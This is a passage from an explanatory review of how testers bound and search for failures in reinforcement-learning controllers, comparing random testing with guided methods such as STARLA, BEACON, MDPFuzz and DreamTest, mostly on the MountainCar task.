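Finally, the developer must not have *adjusted the controller on the same tests*. A developer who retrains on every failing start until all 300 pass will always end with zero failures, so that result gives no bound on the failure rate for new starts. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) makes separate test data an explicit condition of its guarantee, which uses the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. Its method, demonstrated on climate control for a vertical farm, designs the control inputs on one set of simulated scenarios and tests them on another.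 Curcio and colleagues add failing scenarios to the training set, but then restart the verification with new scenarios.

Testing more controllers makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance, even if each gets fresh tests. Suppose a developer produces 20 controllers, each of which fails 1% of the time, and runs 300 new tests on each. Each controller has a 4.9% chance of recording no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. Lefringhausen and colleagues fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With ten attempts and a total error of 5%, each attempt has to pass at 99.5% confidence. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3, so the developer needs about 77% more runs per attempt, which is a modest increase in a fast simulator.

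### Choosing controllers by their failure count

Researchers who compare testing methods want controllers that fail rarely but still have some failures to find. Lin and colleagues repeated training and random testing until they had a controller that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 runs. This selection can distort the failure rate, because the count used to select the controller is also the estimate of how often it fails.

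The distortion is worst near the lower limit. A controller that fails once in a million runs has a 90% chance of passing all 100,000 tests, and the researchers would then discard it. If they keep it, it has almost certainly failed exactly once, and its estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times too high. For any true rate p, the average count among the controllers that pass the "at least one failure" rule is about

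pN / (1 − e^(−pN)).

This gives 1.05 for an expected count of 0.1, and 56 for an expected count of 56, because a controller with that expected count would almost never have zero failures. So the lower limit has no noticeable effect on the estimate for Lin and colleagues' MountainCar controller. The selection matters more for what we can learn from their experiments about testing methods in general. It removes most controllers with failure rates well below 1 in 100,000, for which testers most need something better than random testing.

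Picking the controller with the fewest failures biases the estimated failure rate downward. If 20 controllers each fail 1.5% of the time, they would average 15 failures over 1,000 runs, but the luckiest would typically have about 8. Reporting only that controller's result would give a failure rate of 0.8%, roughly half the true value. The Clopper-Pearson interval would not correct this, since it assumes that the controller was chosen without looking at the failure count.

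A controller chosen for its low failure rate may have been lucky in the tests used to choose it, so its failure rate needs to be measured again on new tests. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* favoured controllers with low failure rates, so its 1.1% could have been too low. The later runs make this unlikely, because a lucky controller should have failed more often in them, and this one failed in 0.91%.

### Starting from a prior belief

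The rule of three describes how often N runs would include at least one failure if the controller's failure rate were above 3/N. It does not give the probability that the failure rate is below 3/N. Calculating that probability requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the tester believed about the failure rate before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the results.

For pass-or-fail tests, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work as if the tester had already seen a failures and b passes. After N clean runs, b increases to b + N, and the expected failure rate is

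a / (a + b + N).

Here is what 300 clean runs imply under three different priors:

| Prior | Expected failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all failure rates equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, a standard "uninformative" choice (a = ½, b = ½) | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Similar controllers fail about once in 10,000 runs (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 0.0097% | 0.029% |

The uniform prior gives almost exactly the same bound as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound about a third lower, even though both priors are meant to represent ignorance. In the last row, the bound was already 0.030% before the test, so the 300 runs barely changed it.

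Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, call the first two approaches pessimistic and note that using data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results. For a learned controller, it is hard to decide what counts as similar. Two networks trained with the same algorithm and different random seeds may fail in different places and at very different rates. A prior based on other controllers is easier to defend if the tester has measured many of them and can show how much their failure rates vary.

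Priors matter most when the tester thinks the controller might be perfect. Say a tester gives even odds that a MountainCar controller never fails and, if it can fail, considers every failure rate equally likely. After 300 clean runs, the tester should be 99.7% sure that the controller is perfect, because this prior assumes that most imperfect controllers would have failed by then. For a colleague who also starts at even odds but believes that an imperfect controller would fail once in 100,000 runs, the same 300 runs raise confidence only from 50% to 50.07%.

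More runs narrow the gap between the two, but slowly, and even a long record without failures gives little assurance that an equally long series of future runs will be free of them. Under the uniform prior, a controller that has passed N runs has a probability of (N + 1)/(2N + 1) of passing the next N as well, which is barely more than half whether N is 100 or 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined this problem for computers in critical roles, which may have to run without failure for much longer than anyone can test them.

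## How do testers search for failures?

Random testing chooses each starting state without using earlier results. Even if the car barely reaches the flag on one run, the next start is no more likely to be near that one. Guided search uses earlier runs, either from testing or from the controller's training, to decide what to try next. This can make failures far easier to find, but the tests no longer come from the operating distribution, so the share that fail does not estimate the controller's failure rate.

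### Breeding failing episodes

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters the best of them, and repeats. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this idea to whole episodes. Their method, STARLA, looks for the same failure on MountainCar as their SMARLA monitor, a car crossing the left border in a modified simulator. It starts from 1,500 random runs and works as follows:

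1. *Group similar states.* The tested controller gives each action a Q-value, a prediction of the total reward that will follow. STARLA sorts the Q-values into buckets of a fixed size. Two states count as the same "abstract state" if their Q-values fall into the same buckets for every action.
2. *Train a predictor.* A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learns to recognize failing episodes from the abstract states they visit.
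3. *Score the episodes.* An episode is fitter if it has a low total reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or a controller that was unsure which action to take.
4. *Cross them over.* STARLA cuts a fit episode at a random step, finds another episode that visits the same abstract state, and swaps their endings.
5. *Mutate them.* It occasionally changes one state slightly and simulates the rest of the episode from there.
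6. *Select and check.* It keeps the best episodes on each measure and repeats the process for up to ten generations. It then runs the resulting episodes in the simulator to see which ones really fail.

Crossover saves time because it needs no simulation, but it can produce impossible episodes. Suppose one car rolls left through −0.80 at a speed of 0.030 and stops short of the border, while another passes the same point at 0.035 and crosses it. If both states fall into the same buckets, STARLA can attach the second car's ending to the first car's beginning, even though the first car was too slow to reach the border.

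The results on MountainCar were modest:

| Budget | Runs | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding the 1,500 starting runs | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Including them | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA's lead over random testing was 19% if its starting runs did not count toward its total number of test runs, and 11% if they did. The controller failed in about 13% of random test runs, so the experiment does not show how STARLA would do on a controller that rarely fails.

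The predictor was 99% accurate on recorded episodes, but these were easy to classify because its input included each whole episode, with any states near the border. It was much less useful on spliced episodes. STARLA produced an average of 2,809 candidate failures per search, of which at most 466 (17%) were real.

The Q-values also look wrong. Zolfagharian and colleagues grouped them into buckets of size 500 for MountainCar, where total rewards lie within a few hundred points of zero. Accurate Q-values would nearly all fall into one or two buckets, so three actions would give at most eight abstract states. STARLA found 93, so many of the network's predictions must have been far outside the range of possible rewards.

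Some of the confirmed failures also depended on false observations. When the controller departed from the planned episode, the testers showed it the planned state instead of the real one, and discarded the episode only if the controller still chose a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by reporting that 99% of these state pairs were similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, and MountainCar's positions are much larger numbers than its velocities. For example, a car at rest at position −1.1 and one at rest at −0.3 have a cosine distance of zero.

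STARLA needs recorded training episodes, a controller with discrete actions, and access to the controller's Q-values. A search on MountainCar took 65 minutes, so STARLA is only worth using when the simulator is slow. In that time, random testing could complete about 850,000 runs at the speed Lin and colleagues measured on their own computer, and would find about 110,000 failures at a failure rate of 13%. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing may do better where simulation is fast.

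### Modelling the safety score

Bayesian optimization looks for the test case with the lowest safety score in as few runs as possible. After each run, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried test case, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near earlier tests and large far from them.

A simple way to choose the next test is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted score and run the test case with the lowest result. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

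| Candidate | Predicted robustness | Uncertainty | Prediction − uncertainty | Prediction − half the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |

Using the full uncertainty leads the search to explore B, about which little is known, while halving it keeps the search on A, which already looks close to failing.

BEACON (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) restricts this search to a small zone that moves. It first runs 20 random simulations and keeps the five with the lowest robustness. For each parameter, the next zone extends one standard deviation either side of the average value in those five simulations. For example, if their starting positions were −0.53, −0.52, −0.51, −0.50 and −0.49, the zone would run from about −0.526 to −0.494. BEACON then uses Bayesian optimization to choose 20 more simulations in that zone, and repeats the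 process. After two zones without improvement, it moves to an unexplored region.

The MountainCar tests varied the starting position (−0.6 to −0.4), the starting velocity (−0.025 to 0.025), the speed cap (0.04 to 0.075) and the engine constant (0.0005 to 0.0025). The table gives the share of simulations that broke one of the speed rules, over 150 repetitions for each budget.

| Simulations allowed | BEACON | Ordinary Bayesian optimization |
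|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.3% | 52.3% |
| 200 | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| 300 | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| 400 | 76.1% | 81.2% |
| 500 | 83.2% | 80.8% |

BEACON had a large advantage only with 100 simulations. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly draws a batch of test cases around the best ones so far, reached 86.9% but used 4,788 simulations on average. Yancosek and Baheri did not compare the methods with random testing, so it is unclear how much any of the three helped. Failures were evidently common, since BEACON needed only about 1.3 simulations to find each one.

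Many of these failures may also have been repeats of the same weakness, because BEACON is designed to concentrate on a shrinking area. The controller may not have caused some of them, since no controller can get a car with the weakest engine over the hill if the cap is below about 0.049. The search tends towards such cases because a stuck car has a much lower robustness than a speeding one.

In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tried to reduce computation by combining accurate simulations with faster, less accurate ones. They modelled the accurate simulator's score as a multiple of the faster simulator's score plus a correction learned from the runs. At each step, their method chooses the test case and simulator expected to reveal the most, per unit of computation, about where the score is lowest.

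In one MountainCar study, testers varied the car's starting position and velocity, the position of the flag, the speed cap and the engine constant. In the first experiment, the less accurate of two simulators added noise to the car's state. In the second, it rounded the state to two decimal places. Over 25 iterations, searching with both simulators took about 24% fewer runs of the accurate simulator than ordinary Bayesian optimization in the first experiment and 12% fewer in the second.

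The average lowest robustness was about −0.054 in both experiments, compared with −0.051 for ordinary Bayesian optimization and −0.042 for random search, so all three methods found clear violations within 25 runs. The speed rule alone cannot give a value below 0.04 − 0.075 = −0.035, so at least some of the worst runs must have broken the other rule, which required the car to reach the flag soon or stay near its start.

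The time saving is hypothetical here. Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that an accurate simulation takes five times as long as a less accurate one, but adding noise or rounding does not make MountainCar any faster to simulate. Under their assumption, using the less accurate simulation for 24% of the 25 runs would cut total simulation time by about 19%.

Their rounding experiment also shows how a low-fidelity simulator can give misleading results. In the range of starts they used, one step changes the velocity of a car at rest by less than 0.005. If the simulator carried the rounded velocity forward, it would round every such change to zero and the car would never move. They presumably avoided this by rounding only the values that the controller or the tester saw.

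Testers can use Bayesian optimization without access to the controller's internals, as long as they can set a test case and read its score. The method works best when similar test cases have similar scores. But on MountainCar, a slightly different start can mean the car needs an extra swing, which abruptly changes its arrival time, and Sinha and colleagues' plot showed how irregular the failure region can be. Yancosek and Baheri list sudden jumps in the score and large numbers of parameters as limitations of BEACON.

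### Learning from training failures

Both families above need failures or near misses to guide them. If a controller fails once in 110,000 runs and the tester sees only pass or fail, the tester has almost nothing to learn from. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed learning from earlier versions of the controller, which failed more often during training.

In one approach, testers recorded the starting conditions and result of each training episode, along with how far training had progressed. They then trained a neural network on this record to predict failure. To test the finished controller, they sampled many starting conditions from the distribution it would face in operation and ran the controller from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this until a run failed.

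They explain why this can work with a simple model. Suppose the probability of failure is

g(start) × h(controller),

where g measures how hard a start is and h measures how weak the controller is. If an early controller has an h 100 times larger than the final one, it provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may estimate h badly for the final controller, but this multiplies every prediction by the same factor and leaves the order of the starts unchanged.

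The table shows the number of runs needed to find a failure. Each figure is the median over five controllers.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | found none | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

Testing with the predictor found a failure 27 times faster than random testing on the driving task and 61 times faster on the humanoid, even counting training time. On the humanoid, random testing would have taken 77 hours on average. The predictor took 70 minutes to train and then found a failure in about six minutes.

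Replaying the starting conditions that caused failures during training was easier to set up but less reliable. One of the five humanoid controllers had learned to handle all of these conditions but still failed from others. On the driving task, fewer than 20 of the conditions that had caused failures belonged to the operating distribution, and the final controllers passed all of those.

The method depends on early and late controllers failing in related ways, which they might not do in MountainCar. An early controller that always pushes right fails from every standard start, so its record doesn't show which starts are hard. If a later controller fails only near the valley bottom, that record won't help the tester find those failures.

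Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) encountered a milder form of this problem in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*. They tested controllers that had to brake a car before it hit an obstacle 100 metres away, and found that the predictor's performance varied a lot with the training process. Controllers do not improve steadily, so old failures can predict new ones poorly. To reduce the problem, the researchers used only the last 300 of 5,000 training episodes for one controller and the last 5,000 of 15,000 for another.

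They also tried a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a few overlapping bell curves to the recorded failures and draws new test cases from those curves. The combined method alternated between test cases from the predictor and from the mixture model, and updated the mixture model with each failure the predictor found. The table gives the average number of runs per failure, over 100 failures.

| Task | Random testing | Predictor | Mixture model | Combined |
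|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the car's speed varies | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Speed and a slippery patch vary | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

In a separate search for ten failures on the second task, random testing needed an average of 30,298 runs per failure, compared with 24 for the predictor and 6 for the mixture model. One unlucky search of 131,188 runs made up over 40% of random testing's total. Without it, the average is about 19,000, still hundreds of times more than either guided method needed.

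The mixture model did badly on the first task. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute poor results like this to failures during training that lie far from the final controller's failures. The predictor did well with the same record because it only has to rank test cases, whereas the mixture model has to place its bell curves where the final controller fails.

The first task also makes every guided method look better than it is, because its test case is a single number. A tester could try every whole-number speed from 1 to 100 mph in 100 runs. If the controller fails only at the highest speeds, its failure rate of 1 in 10,738 corresponds to speeds above about 79 mph. Stopping from that speed within 100 metres requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.64, so no controller could pass on a wet road.

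### Searching the predictor, and imagining the run

Uesato and colleagues' method can only choose among the starts it draws. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used a search to construct more promising ones. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the passes and failures in the training log, then changes a test case step by step to raise its predicted probability of failure. It calculates which part of the test case most influences the prediction and changes that part first.

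In a parking task, for example, Indago can move the car's starting point, turn the car or rearrange the parked vehicles. The developers write rules that keep the task possible, such as a ban on parking another vehicle in the target space. On three tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' approach did.

Both methods predict the result from the test case alone. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses what happened during each training episode. It trains a *world model*, a network that takes a test case and predicts the controller's first action, the resulting state, the next action and so on, without running the simulator or the controller.

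At each imagined step, the model predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. DreamTest combines them into a score. Here is an invented episode of three steps:

| Step | Chance of ending, if still running | Overall chance of ending here | Chance that this ending is a failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.02 |
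| 2 | 50% | 45% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 100% | 45% | 60% | 0.27 |

The score is 0.65. DreamTest averages this over several imagined episodes, then sends the test cases with the highest scores to the real simulator.

Before comparing methods, Xu and colleagues re-ran most of the test cases in the training logs with the final controllers. Many labels turned out to be out of date:

| Task | Test cases re-run | Failed before, passed now | Passed before, failed now |
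|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar, a simulated self-driving car | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

When test cases were re-run, 2% to 10% of all labels changed. Because most test cases were passes, even this small share could include many of the failures that a search relies on. If the re-run cases had the same failure rate as the full logs, about 60% of the recorded failures on Parking and Humanoid no longer failed, as did nearly 40% on DonkeyCar.

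Not all of these changes mean that the controller improved. On Humanoid, nearly equal numbers of test cases changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail, as chance alone would produce if the same case sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Xu and colleagues ran each case only once, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the changes came from chance or from improvement in the controller.

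Xu and colleagues found that a search can waste effort on failures the tester already has. Indago's search algorithms start from recorded failures. When they used one of these, a genetic algorithm, with DreamTest on DonkeyCar, it produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. They therefore counted only new failures. Near-copies still count, since a test case is considered new if any of its numbers differs in the fourth decimal place.

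| Task | New failures in 50 runs, best DreamTest search | Best search with another predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference on Humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found less than one new failure per 50 runs on Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on Humanoid.

Imagining the episode helped most on DonkeyCar. When Xu and colleagues removed this step but kept the rest of the trained model, the model's ability to rank failures above passes fell by more than half. On Humanoid, removing the step hardly affected this ability, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall.

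DreamTest needs a log of every observation, action and reward, which developers may not have kept. It also imitates the controller from that log instead of running the finished version, so it can reproduce behaviour that the controller no longer shows. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes kept driving past the point where the real one crashed. The simulator checks every proposed failure, which filters out false alarms, but these errors can still cause DreamTest to miss some failures.

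Xu and colleagues did not test DreamTest on MountainCar, where it would make little sense because it is slower than the simulator. Their set of ten models takes about 10 milliseconds to score one test case, while running the case in MountainCar itself takes about 5 milliseconds at the speed Lin and colleagues measured.

### Interfering during the run

All the methods so far fix the test case before the run, apart from STARLA's mutations and false observations. Adaptive stress testing uses an *adversary*, an opponent that acts at every step. Testers train it with reinforcement learning to choose disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, that make the controller fail.

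An adversary free to do anything would produce absurd failures, such as a hurricane on a calm day. Adaptive stress testing therefore rewards it for causing failures with likely disturbances. Corso and colleagues give a cost function that expresses this goal, in which lower is better for the adversary:

- if the run is safe, the cost is its safety score
- if the run fails, the cost is minus the probability density of its disturbances.

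The adversary first learns to bring the car closer to failure. Once it can cause failures, it looks for more probable ones.

Suppose that the disturbances on MountainCar are small, independent changes to the car's velocity, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The density of a sequence of changes x₁, x₂, … is then proportional to

exp(−(x₁² + x₂² + …) / 2σ²).

One change of 4σ adds 16σ² to the sum of squares, and so do sixteen changes of 1σ. The two sequences are equally likely, but the sixteen small changes can reduce the car's speed by four times as much in total. The adversary will therefore tend to find long runs of small harmful changes instead of a single large one. A person writing test cases by hand could easily miss such runs.

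The tester must be able to intervene at every step of the simulation, and usually to read its current state, but does not need to see inside the controller. The result depends heavily on the assumed disturbances. For example, if real gusts last for several seconds, a model that treats the wind at each step as independent will greatly underestimate how often sustained wind occurs.

The tester also has to keep the task possible. If the adversary always pushes against the car's motion with a force of 0.0005, a controller that drives at full throttle in the direction of motion has an effective engine constant of 0.001 instead of 0.0015. The car can still reach the flag with this value, which is the one used in the discrete version. If the adversary's force is 0.0015, it cancels the engine completely and no controller can pass.

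Even a perfect adversary finds only the most likely failure. A controller with one fairly likely failure may be safer than one with a million slightly less likely failures.

An adversary can also alter what the controller observes without interfering with the car. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) presented a tool that lets testers insert their own code before and after each step of a Gymnasium task. In their MountainCar example, they used it to corrupt the observation after every action with the *fast gradient sign method*. This method calculates how the controller's preference for its chosen action changes with each number in the observation. It then shifts each number by a small amount, ε, in the direction that weakens that preference.

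Calculating these changes requires access to the controller's weights, but Gimitest also supports attacks that don't. Gross and colleagues plotted the states in which the attack changed the controller's action. Most were near the start of the run or on the left slope, where the car was building momentum.

The study defines failure as not reaching the top within 200 steps, but does not report how many runs failed. A changed action is much weaker evidence than a failed run, because one push in the wrong direction may delay the car by only a step or two. The fast gradient sign method also targets only the current action. An adversary that plans ahead could interfere only in states where the car cannot recover from a mistake.

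The size of ε needs care on MountainCar because position and velocity have very different ranges. An ε of 0.01 is less than 1% of the position range but 7% of the velocity range. In the first few steps of a standard run, the car's true speed is below 0.01, so an error of that size can reverse the sign of the observed velocity and mislead even a controller that has learned the task perfectly.

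## Does guided search beat random testing?

The developers of a guided search method usually evaluate it themselves, often without comparing it to random testing. Two studies from July 2026 compared several methods, with random testing as a baseline. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Kang, You and colleagues, gave each method 12 hours to find as many failures as possible. On MountainCar, the best guided method found only 2% more failures than random testing. In the second study, Lin and colleagues counted the tests each method needed to find a first failure. The best guided methods needed far fewer than random testing, although the count left out some of the work the guided methods do.

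Most of the methods are *fuzzers*. A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, called seeds, changes them at random and adds the most promising altered inputs to the pool.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, proposed a fuzzer that works as follows:

1. *Fill the pool.* MDPFuzz runs a set of random starts, then runs each again with a tiny change. The difference in total reward is the start's *sensitivity*.
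2. *Pick and alter.* It chooses a start with probability proportional to its sensitivity and changes it slightly. If three starts have sensitivities of 1, 3 and 6, the last has a 60% chance of selection.
3. *Run and sort.* It records the altered start if the controller fails. If the controller passes, the start joins the pool only if it earned less reward than the original or led through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

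MDPFuzz judges how familiar a run is by estimating its probability. It does this with two Gaussian mixture models, one fitted to single states and the other to pairs of consecutive states. Pang and colleagues compare this method to code coverage, which measures how much of a program a set of tests has executed. Estimating the probability of a 200-state run takes 401 density calculations.

In the original experiments, MDPFuzz found more failures than a simpler version without the coverage model. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni et al., 2024) reports serious errors in MDPFuzz's code. In a game where several agents must avoid colliding, for example, the code filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of their starting states. The code for the simpler version was missing for most tasks. Where it existed, it still calculated coverage and then ignored the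 result, so it gained no speed. With the errors fixed, the simpler version found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks.

The same team then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The coverage model more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA. Both versions beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, where all three methods tied. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and the controller failed about 0.5% of the time.

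The two 2026 studies therefore use the name MDPFuzz for different programs. Kang and colleagues used an updated version, apparently the simpler one, and cite the replication as their reason. Lin and colleagues kept the coverage model except on the simulated humanoid, where it took about 553 seconds to analyse one test.

### Four other guided methods

*CureFuzz*, described in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025), measures novelty faster than MDPFuzz. It uses two small neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first network's output on every state the controller visits. The copy is poor on unfamiliar states, so a large error indicates a new state. CureFuzz prioritizes starting states with high novelty, a low reward, or a final state that changes a lot when the start changes slightly. On BipedalWalker,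 its novelty calculation took 0.011 seconds, while MDPFuzz took 0.97 seconds.

*SeqDivFuzz* is designed to save simulation time by stopping a run if its states are too similar to those of earlier runs. A neural network compares the states while the run is in progress.

*Quality-diversity search* looks for failures that happen in different ways. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) divided the possible behaviours into a 50-by-50 grid. On Lunar Lander, the two axes were where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. The search keeps only the test with the lowest reward in each cell and alters the kept tests to produce new ones. With 5,000 tests, it found 30% more failures than random testing on BipedalWalker and up to 206% more on Lunar Lander.

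*G-Model* generates test cases with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. In *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained this network to favour test cases whose runs end in unfamiliar states.

### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, places each new test in the largest gap between existing tests and gives priority to the starting states that a person expects to be hardest. It does not use the results of earlier tests.

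Suppose a test case is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tries 1 next because it is 0.3 away from the nearest number already tried, farther than any other point in the range. It then tries 0.5, which is 0.2 away from its nearest neighbours, 0.3 and 0.7.

The ends of the range have an advantage because a point there has a neighbour on only one side. This is useful on CartPole, where the hardest starts are at the extremes. On MountainCar, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be in the middle, at position −0.5 and zero velocity. They therefore flipped each half of the range, which moves both ends to the middle and the middle to the ends. If 0 to 1 stands for positions from −1 to 0, the example becomes:

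| Test | Before the flip | MountainCar position |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Existing | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Existing | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Existing | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| First new test | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second new test | 0.5 | −1.0 |

In practice the method adds a small random shift, so it rarely repeats a start exactly.

Finding the emptiest spot is much harder with more than one dimension, so the method handles the dimensions one at a time. It starts with the dimension that has the largest relative gap and chooses a value in that gap. It then keeps only the existing tests close to that value and looks for the largest gap among them in the next dimension. On MountainCar, after about 100 tests, it would keep roughly the 10 closest.

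### Twelve hours per method

Kang and colleagues compared methods that others had developed, running each one five times per task. They counted *unique crashes*, which differ in their start or trajectory, and excluded any that a second policy could not avoid.

| Method | MountainCar: tests | Crashes | BipedalWalker: tests | Crashes | CARLA: tests | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
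| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| Quality-diversity | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

On MountainCar, MDPFuzz and random testing effectively tied. MDPFuzz found 130 more crashes, but the counts typically varied by 105 to 155 between repeats. MDPFuzz ranked above every other method in the study's significance test, but that ranking combines all three tasks and doesn't show the result for MountainCar alone.

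MDPFuzz's lead of 49% on BipedalWalker is much more convincing. On CARLA, random testing dropped to fourth place, although the order is uncertain. Quality-diversity search found 38 more crashes than random testing, but its count varied so much that the standard error of its average is about 60. G-Model's smaller lead of 31 crashes is more reliable because its results varied less.

CureFuzz's poor result on BipedalWalker reverses an earlier finding. He, Yang and colleagues found 658 crashes with CureFuzz and 126 with MDPFuzz, but they used the original MDPFuzz, which has a slow coverage model. In the new study, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discarded seeds so quickly that they had none left within eight hours on BipedalWalker and four on MountainCar. CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds on BipedalWalker and found 1,000 crashes, with almost no variation between repeats. If it drops each seed after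 one crash, that total reflects how it discards seeds rather than how well it searches.

### Speed against hit rate

The number of crashes found is the number of tests multiplied by the share that crash. Guidance raises the share but usually slows testing down. Here are both effects relative to random testing:

| Method and task | Tests run | Share that crashed | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|---|
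| MDPFuzz, MountainCar | 0.71× | 1.44× | 1.02× |
| MDPFuzz, BipedalWalker | 0.81× | 1.83× | 1.49× |
| Quality-diversity, BipedalWalker | 0.30× | 3.07× | 0.91× |
| MDPFuzz, CARLA | 0.80× | 2.30× | 1.85× |

Let t be the time random testing takes per test, o the extra time guidance takes, and r the ratio of the two crash shares. Guided search then finds more crashes in the same time if

r > 1 + o/t.

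On BipedalWalker, random testing took 97 milliseconds per test and quality-diversity search took 327, so the overhead o is 230 milliseconds and the right-hand side is about 3.4. Quality-diversity search's ratio is 3.07, slightly below that threshold. With the same overhead and crash shares, it would have beaten random testing if each simulation had taken more than about 111 milliseconds. It looked better in the study by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues because that study gave every method the same number of tests instead of the same amount of time, which left out the overhead.

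Random testing took about 18 seconds per test on CARLA, so taking a fraction of a second to choose the next test hardly matters. SeqDivFuzz completed fewer CARLA tests than random testing did, even though it cuts runs short and so should benefit most from a slow simulator.

### How many different failures?

A count of unique crashes can exaggerate how much a tester has learned. On MountainCar, Kang and colleagues varied only the starting position, so two crashes from almost identical positions count separately. Testing 10,000 evenly spaced positions at the speed of random testing would take about 11 minutes and would find all but the narrowest intervals where the controller fails. Most of the 12 hours probably went to finding more failing positions in the same intervals.

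Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by trajectory to measure how varied they were. They reduced each trajectory to a few numbers that captured most of the variation, then applied a clustering algorithm. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each crash is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
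|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

On MountainCar, thousands of crashes fell into two clusters, whichever method found them. Even two may be an overestimate. The procedure probably can't return fewer, because the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster.

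The clusters can correspond to real differences. In the BipedalWalker examples that Kang and colleagues examined, the robot fell forwards in one cluster and backwards in another. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of crash, while G-Model found the most kinds. A tester who counted only unique crashes would have preferred MDPFuzz. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring new failures and distinct failure behaviours separately.

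The study credits SeqDivFuzz with the most varied crash behaviour on BipedalWalker, with a score of 8. In the study's table, however, 8 is the score for the variety of test cases that led to crashes. SeqDivFuzz scored 2.0 for variety of behaviour, so its varied test cases did not produce varied crash behaviour.

Kang and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the starting states from which different methods caused crashes, and they suggest combining methods to cover more weaknesses. If they counted only identical starting states as overlap, this result is weak support for combining methods, because two methods that draw decimal numbers from the same small interval will rarely pick the same one, even if they are finding the same weakness.

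### Tests to the first failure

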